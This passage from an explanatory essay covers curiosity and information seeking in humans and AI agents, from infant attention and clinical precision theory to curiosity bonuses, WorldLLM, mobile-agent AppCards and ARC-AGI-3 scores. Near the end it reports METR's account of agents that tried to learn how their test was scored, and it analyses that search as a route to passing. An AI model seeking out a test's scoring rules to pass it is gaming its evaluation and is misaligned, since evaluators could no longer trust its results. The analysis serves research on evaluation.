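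Alotaibi doesn't reject the framework. The review cites brain-imaging models in which experimenters changed the precision of a signal and saw a matching change in how strongly cells in the cortex inhibited themselves. That kind of account is testable because it predicts a particular change in a particular place. But Alotaibi selected the studies by judgement instead of searching systematically, so the review can show where the theory is vague but not what proportion of its predictions have held up.

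Lao-Rodríguez and colleagues (July 2026) describe the same danger as circular reasoning. If a clinician infers abnormal precision from someone's symptoms, precision can't then explain those symptoms. Researchers can avoid this by measuring precision separately. They can estimate a person's learning rate from a task unrelated to the symptoms, then check whether that rate predicts the symptoms. They can also look for physical signs, such as mismatch negativity or pupil size, which tracks information gain as people update their beliefs. No single sign measures precision directly.

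Reynolds raised a similar objection to precision as an account of relevance. The clinical work offers a way to measure precision before the behaviour it should explain, which the philosophical debate lacked. So far, the clinical evidence is strongest for the claim that people differ in how they adjust their learning to a changing world, and much weaker for the claim that these differences cause autism or psychosis.

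### Hunger, fatigue and a short life

People's ability to turn away from randomness may owe less to curiosity than it seems, because tiredness and hunger also make them stop looking. Kidd and colleagues found that the rate at which infants looked away rose by about 3% with each new sequence, whatever was on the screen, probably because they were getting tired. Over 32 sequences, that compounds to about two and a half times the starting rate. Hunger can also interrupt an adult watching random noise on a television. A software agent has no comparable reason to stop unless its designers build one in, so an engineer who wanted to copy human curiosity would first have to separate it from these other influences.

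Effort can also keep people from learning about things they are curious about. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, ran three experiments in which 419 adults rated their curiosity about trivia questions. In the first, they had to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see each answer. Their average curiosity was practically the same, at 3.53 and 3.56 on a seven-point scale. In the second, those who could skip the rest of an answer chose to see 4.9 out of ten easy answers and 4.1 out of ten that took more effort. Results were similar when people had to solve a word puzzle that they might fail. An observer who saw only people's choices would therefore underestimate how curious they were.

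A person's time is limited too. Someone with 250 turns in a game, or a few decades of work, has good reason to drop a subject that may take years to yield anything. The same subject might need little time from an agent that can practise in thousands of copies at once, as the Super Mario agents did. An agent that copied the human habit of moving on would give up on hard problems to save time it may have plenty of.

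In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) argue that human thinking suits the conditions people live in, including limited attention, slow reasoning, changing goals and experiments that use up resources. They recommend giving machines similar ways of thinking when the machines work under similar conditions, as a household robot would more than a program that plays Atari games.

They also describe people's ability to build a new causal model of something unfamiliar on the spot, which none of the curiosity experiments isolate. People often do this by analogy, for example by guessing how a bowl will behave from what they know about cups. They do it so readily that they sometimes see causes where there are none. When curiosity leads someone to something their model can't explain, this ability may supply the missing variable.

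## Curiosity in language-model agents

A language model can't choose what to examine while it learns about the world, whereas an infant who sees a ball roll through a wall can pick up the ball and bang it. The model's developers gather a very large body of text (a corpus) and train a neural network to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is the network's prediction error, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave that token.

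Some curious agents receive prediction error as a reward, so they go where it is high. Training a language model lowers prediction error on text that people chose, and the model cannot select different text. If the corpus has ten pages on lighthouse maintenance, the model trains on those ten pages, however badly it would predict an eleventh.

The model's breadth therefore comes from the corpus, not from a drive to seek information. The model can be very broad because people write about almost everything. Training also favours any variable that helps predict the text. In a novel, a character who slams the front door will probably speak sharply in the next line, so a network trained on many such scenes can predict the text better by representing moods, the variable that the household robot lacked. A language model can gain new variables this way without curiosity.

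Developers normally stop changing the network's weights before people start using it. After that, new information exists for the model only as text, such as the conversation so far, its notes and the documents it fetches. The model can still add to its world model by writing something down. A drive to seek information can come from the software around the model at this stage, or from further training beforehand in which developers reward information seeking.

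### A bonus for unusual solutions

After training a model on text, many developers train it further with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, the model writes a solution and earns a reward if a program finds the final answer correct. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a common failure of this method, in which the model soon settles on a few ways of reasoning and stops trying others.

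They first tried a count-based bonus. They converted each solution into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted how often each cell came up. The lists left out the differences in reasoning that the bonus was supposed to reward, so most solutions landed in the same cell or a neighbouring one, and the counts barely distinguished them.

Their next bonus was the model's surprise at its own solution:

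B = −(1/T) Σ ln π(o_t)

T is the number of tokens in the solution, and π(o_t) is the probability the model gave to token t when it wrote it. The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for the answer, α scales the surprise, κ caps the bonus at a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that the researchers can lower during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1, α = 0.5 and κ = 5.

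| Solution | Surprise per token (nats) | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Right, unusual | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

The model gets more reward for an unusual correct solution than for a common one, and it loses the most reward for a wrong solution it was confident in. The cap keeps it from gaining reward by writing unusual but wrong solutions.

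Dai and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, and averaged its accuracy over four sets of maths problems. The model trained without the bonus scored 48.2%. With a bonus that stayed strong early in training and then stopped abruptly, it scored 50.6%. With a bonus that never faded, it scored 48.2% again and kept fluctuating instead of settling. Two gentler schedules gave 48.7% and 49.7%. The gains are small, and the tables show no spread across repeated training runs, so some of the difference may be luck.

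A second version used up to 16 separate estimates of the reward a partial solution would lead to, and added a bonus where they disagreed. The average rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 estimates but hardly changed with two. The disagreement shrank steadily during training and was larger on problems from outside the training set, much as in curious agents that play games.

The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right solutions than in its wrong ones. In ordinary training, this gap was there at first but gradually disappeared. Keeping this gap could matter more for information seeking than two points of accuracy, because an agent that is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong can't tell when to look something up.

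The surprise in this method concerns only the model's own writing, though. The bonus widens the range of solutions the model tries on problems researchers picked. The best schedule also removed the bonus before training ended. No one calculates a bonus once people are using the model, so any exploring it does then was learned in training.

### Hypotheses in plain language

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that collects evidence, which is closer to the curious agents of the earlier experiments. The system acts in a text game that has no score and contains water, seeds, plant-eating animals and larger animals. Water makes a seed grow, one grown plant makes a small baby animal grow, and a big baby animal needs two grown plants.

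The system has three parts. A language model called the Statistician predicts the result of each action from the situation, the action and a list of plain-language hypotheses. A second copy of the model, the Scientist, proposes changes to the list. An agent called the Experimenter plays the game and is rewarded by the Statistician's prediction error. Bad predictions therefore trigger the Experimenter's information seeking, which aims to collect evidence against the current hypotheses.

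In each of 400 rounds, the Scientist saw 150 recent events and made several proposals. The system always accepted a proposal that made those events more probable. If a proposal lowered their log probability by d nats, the system accepted it with probability e^(−d), which is about half the time for a drop of 0.69 nats and less than 1% of the time for a drop of 5. Accepting some worse proposals gave the system a chance to escape from a list that was better than its close neighbours but still wrong.

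The table shows how often the right outcome was among the Statistician's three likeliest predictions, averaged over eight runs.

| Event | No hypotheses | Random actions | Prediction-error reward | Scripted curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving onto an object | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picking up one object | 100% | 48% | 67% | 88% |
| Holding two objects | 0% | 7% | 34% | 0% |
| Growing a plant | 0% | 18% | 74% | 85% |
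| Growing a small animal | 0% | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| Growing a big animal | 0% | 4% | 29% | 54% |

Curiosity clearly beat random actions for plants, although results varied a lot between runs. The evidence is weaker for animals, since the test included only six cases of a small animal growing and three of a big one. A script that moved from easy events to hard ones did better than curiosity on all three kinds of growth. The hypotheses also made the model worse at predicting what happens when the player picks up one particular object, which it had always predicted correctly without them.

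Prediction error may have worked well in this game for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so long sentences are harder to predict. If the model gives every word a probability of 0.9, a five-word description has an error of 0.53 nats and a twenty-word one 2.1. The more complicated events in the game had longer descriptions, so the reward happened to steer the Experimenter towards them. Levy and colleagues don't expect this in more complex environments. They acknowledge that this kind of reward is vulnerable to a noisy television, but they didn't test the system with one.

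A reward for learning progress on single events did badly. The progress estimates were noisy, the Experimenter spent most of its time moving from object to object, and the system predicted plant growth only 3% of the time. When the researchers grouped events into six types by hand and measured progress within each type, the system predicted plant growth 40% of the time.

The Experimenter is also not a language model. It is a small network with two layers of 64 units that reads a symbolic description of the game instead of the text. Levy and colleagues separated the roles to keep the experiment simple, and they suggest that one language model might eventually fill all three. The study shows that a curious agent can gather evidence for a language model, without showing that the language model itself is curious.

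#### Rules or examples

A language model trained on a huge corpus can propose that water makes seeds grow without anyone having listed that hypothesis, because the idea was already in the corpus. This makes writing hypotheses in words look more like a route to model expansion than it is. The model didn't already know how this game works or how its results are worded.

The researchers tested how well the additions carried over by rewording the game's descriptions. Accuracy on every kind of growth fell to zero. A comparison version, in which they had retrained the Statistician's weights directly on the collected events, had perfect accuracy in the original game. After the rewording, it still predicted 67% of cases of a big animal growing, 21% for small animals and 7% for plants. Many of the Scientist's hypotheses contained examples of particular events, which no longer matched the new wording.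 The researchers suggest using a more capable model and favouring shorter lists of hypotheses, which might push the Scientist towards general rules.

### Looking things up on a phone

Other designers put the trigger into the software that an agent uses while it works. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, built one for agents that operate a smartphone. The model predicts a description of the next screen before each action, then describes the screen it sees afterwards. The software compares the two sets of word probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 bit when they have nothing in common.

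If the model predicted a settings menu with probability 0.9 and a login page with probability 0.1, and the description of the real screen gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is 0.53 bits. The software adds a small correction for unlikely words and keeps a running total for each app, giving some steps more weight than others. When the total passes a threshold, the software searches the app's documentation, its source code and records of earlier sessions. It condenses the results into an "AppCard", which lists what the app does, what its buttons mean and how to handle common errors. The agent reads the card the next time it uses the app.

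In one task, the agent had to copy expenses from a picture in an app called Simple Gallery Pro. Without a card, it kept confusing that app with the phone's own gallery and ran out of steps, but with cards for the apps involved it finished the task.

Li and colleagues tested three models on the 116 tasks of the AndroidWorld benchmark.

| Model | Without cards | With cards | Hard tasks solved (of 19) |
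|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 11, then 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 71.6% | 9, then 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 61.2% | 60.3% | 10, then 6 |

GPT-5 solved five more tasks with cards and Gemini seven more, while Grok solved one fewer. The researchers think weaker models may struggle to use the extra information. These results can't show whether curiosity helped, because every test with cards was compared only with a test without them. An agent given cards for every app from the start, with no trigger, might have done equally well.

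The trigger is also closer to surprise than to information gain, so a news app with new headlines every hour would keep adding to the total even if the agent understood the app perfectly. This is a mild form of the noisy-TV problem, because the agent would run an unnecessary search but wouldn't get stuck watching the headlines.

This agent looks things up only about apps that a task has led it to open. Its knowledge will widen if people give it varied tasks. The agent never makes predictions about an app that doesn't come up, so that app adds nothing to its total prediction error.

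### Do models explore unprompted?

Designers built information seeking into all these systems, but Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) whether language models explore without an added bonus or trigger. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among several options that gave rewards at different, unknown rates.

The task is simple but requires exploration. Suppose there are five buttons, one of which pays 60% of the time and the others 40%. An agent that presses each button once and then always chooses the one with the highest average so far will abandon the best button at least about 35% of the time. That is the chance that the best button fails on its first press while at least one other pays. The best button's average is then zero and the other button's average always stays above zero, so the agent never presses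 the best button again.

The language models often behaved similarly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried many ways of presenting the task and found only one that produced satisfactory exploration. It used GPT-4, asked the model to reason step by step, and replaced the raw history of choices with a summary of how often each option had produced a reward. The models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It shows how much depended on help with record-keeping, which became important again in a much harder test.

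### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that the non-profit ARC Prize published in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they have to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and then win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize lists exploration first among the four abilities the benchmark tests, arguing that agents in the real world must actively obtain information.

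Scores rose from almost nothing to nearly the maximum in about six months.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model at the March 2026 release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), provider adapter | 99.9% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, for which its staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces. The July figure comes from *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the last two from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both also by ARC Prize.

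A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The standard harness result of 62.7% is therefore the one to compare with other models, while 99.9% is Astra's result with the memory features OpenAI designed for it.

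In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Astra does build world models in these games. It kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, in a shorthand it invented as it played. In another set-up, where it could also write and run programs, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat, one for the patrols and one to check its predictions against what happened.

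This expands the agent's world model, but only in the notes and programs. The network's weights stayed the same, and they must already have encoded some information about what a guard or a patrol is.

#### What the score measures

A high score shows skill at exploring, but not a standing wish to explore. This is partly because the games come without instructions, so any player who wants to win has to find out how they work, even if they aren't curious.

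ARC Prize's scoring even works against curiosity, because it compares the number of actions a player takes with the number taken by the median person who finished the level. With the provider adapter, Astra took fewer actions than this person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. If a game has ten rooms and the exit is in the third, a player who leaves on finding it will score better than one who first looks into the other seven. The scoring therefore favors learning only what is needed to finish, so a high-scoring player's model may cover only a small part of the game.

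The effect of the settings supports the same conclusion. On the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did before each move. With the provider adapter, which let it remember more, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning, including none. It is simpler to suppose that memory made Astra's exploration more effective than that it changed what Astra wanted, if it wanted anything.

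The ARC-AGI-3 games also end, so a score doesn't show whether an agent would keep exploring with nothing left to win. ARC Prize describes the games' rules and goals as deterministic and closed, says they don't capture the open-endedness of the real world, and does not claim that Astra's result amounts to general intelligence. A test for a lasting wish to explore would have to continue after the last level, with free moves and places still unexplored. The experiment with the 50 random pictures came closer to this, because some people who had already found the best goal kept going back to the pictures.

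### Information as a means to an end

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents in a July incident seemed driven mainly by trying to understand how their test was scored. This is information seeking, and it occurred without a curiosity bonus. But an agent that cares only about its score also has a good reason to learn how the scoring works.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing a test without knowing how the scoring works and an 80% chance if it knows. An agent that values only passing will look for the scoring rules whenever the search itself lowers its chance of passing by less than 30 percentage points. As with the sign in the maze, an observer could not tell from the agent's search whether it valued the information for its own sake.

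An agent's written reasoning may help show why it sought information. For example, it might write that it needs the rules to pass. This evidence is also limited, because language models are trained on many sentences in which people explain why they wanted to know something, and they can produce such an explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action.

A better way to separate intrinsic curiosity from instrumental information seeking is to look at cases where the information is useless for the task. Once a test is over and its result can't change, an agent that wanted only to pass has no reason to read the scoring program, but an agent with an intrinsic drive would still have a reason if it expected to learn something. If an agent did read it, researchers would have to check that this wasn't a habit from training tasks where reading such files had helped. Such a habit could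 still widen the agent's world model, but it might disappear after further training on tasks where reading the files only wasted time.

The two agents would also stop at different points. Suppose the scoring program checks three files in a folder of a hundred. Once the agent whose goal is to pass learns this, it has no use for the other 97. If it gets a different test the next day, it will start looking again for whatever is useful for that test.
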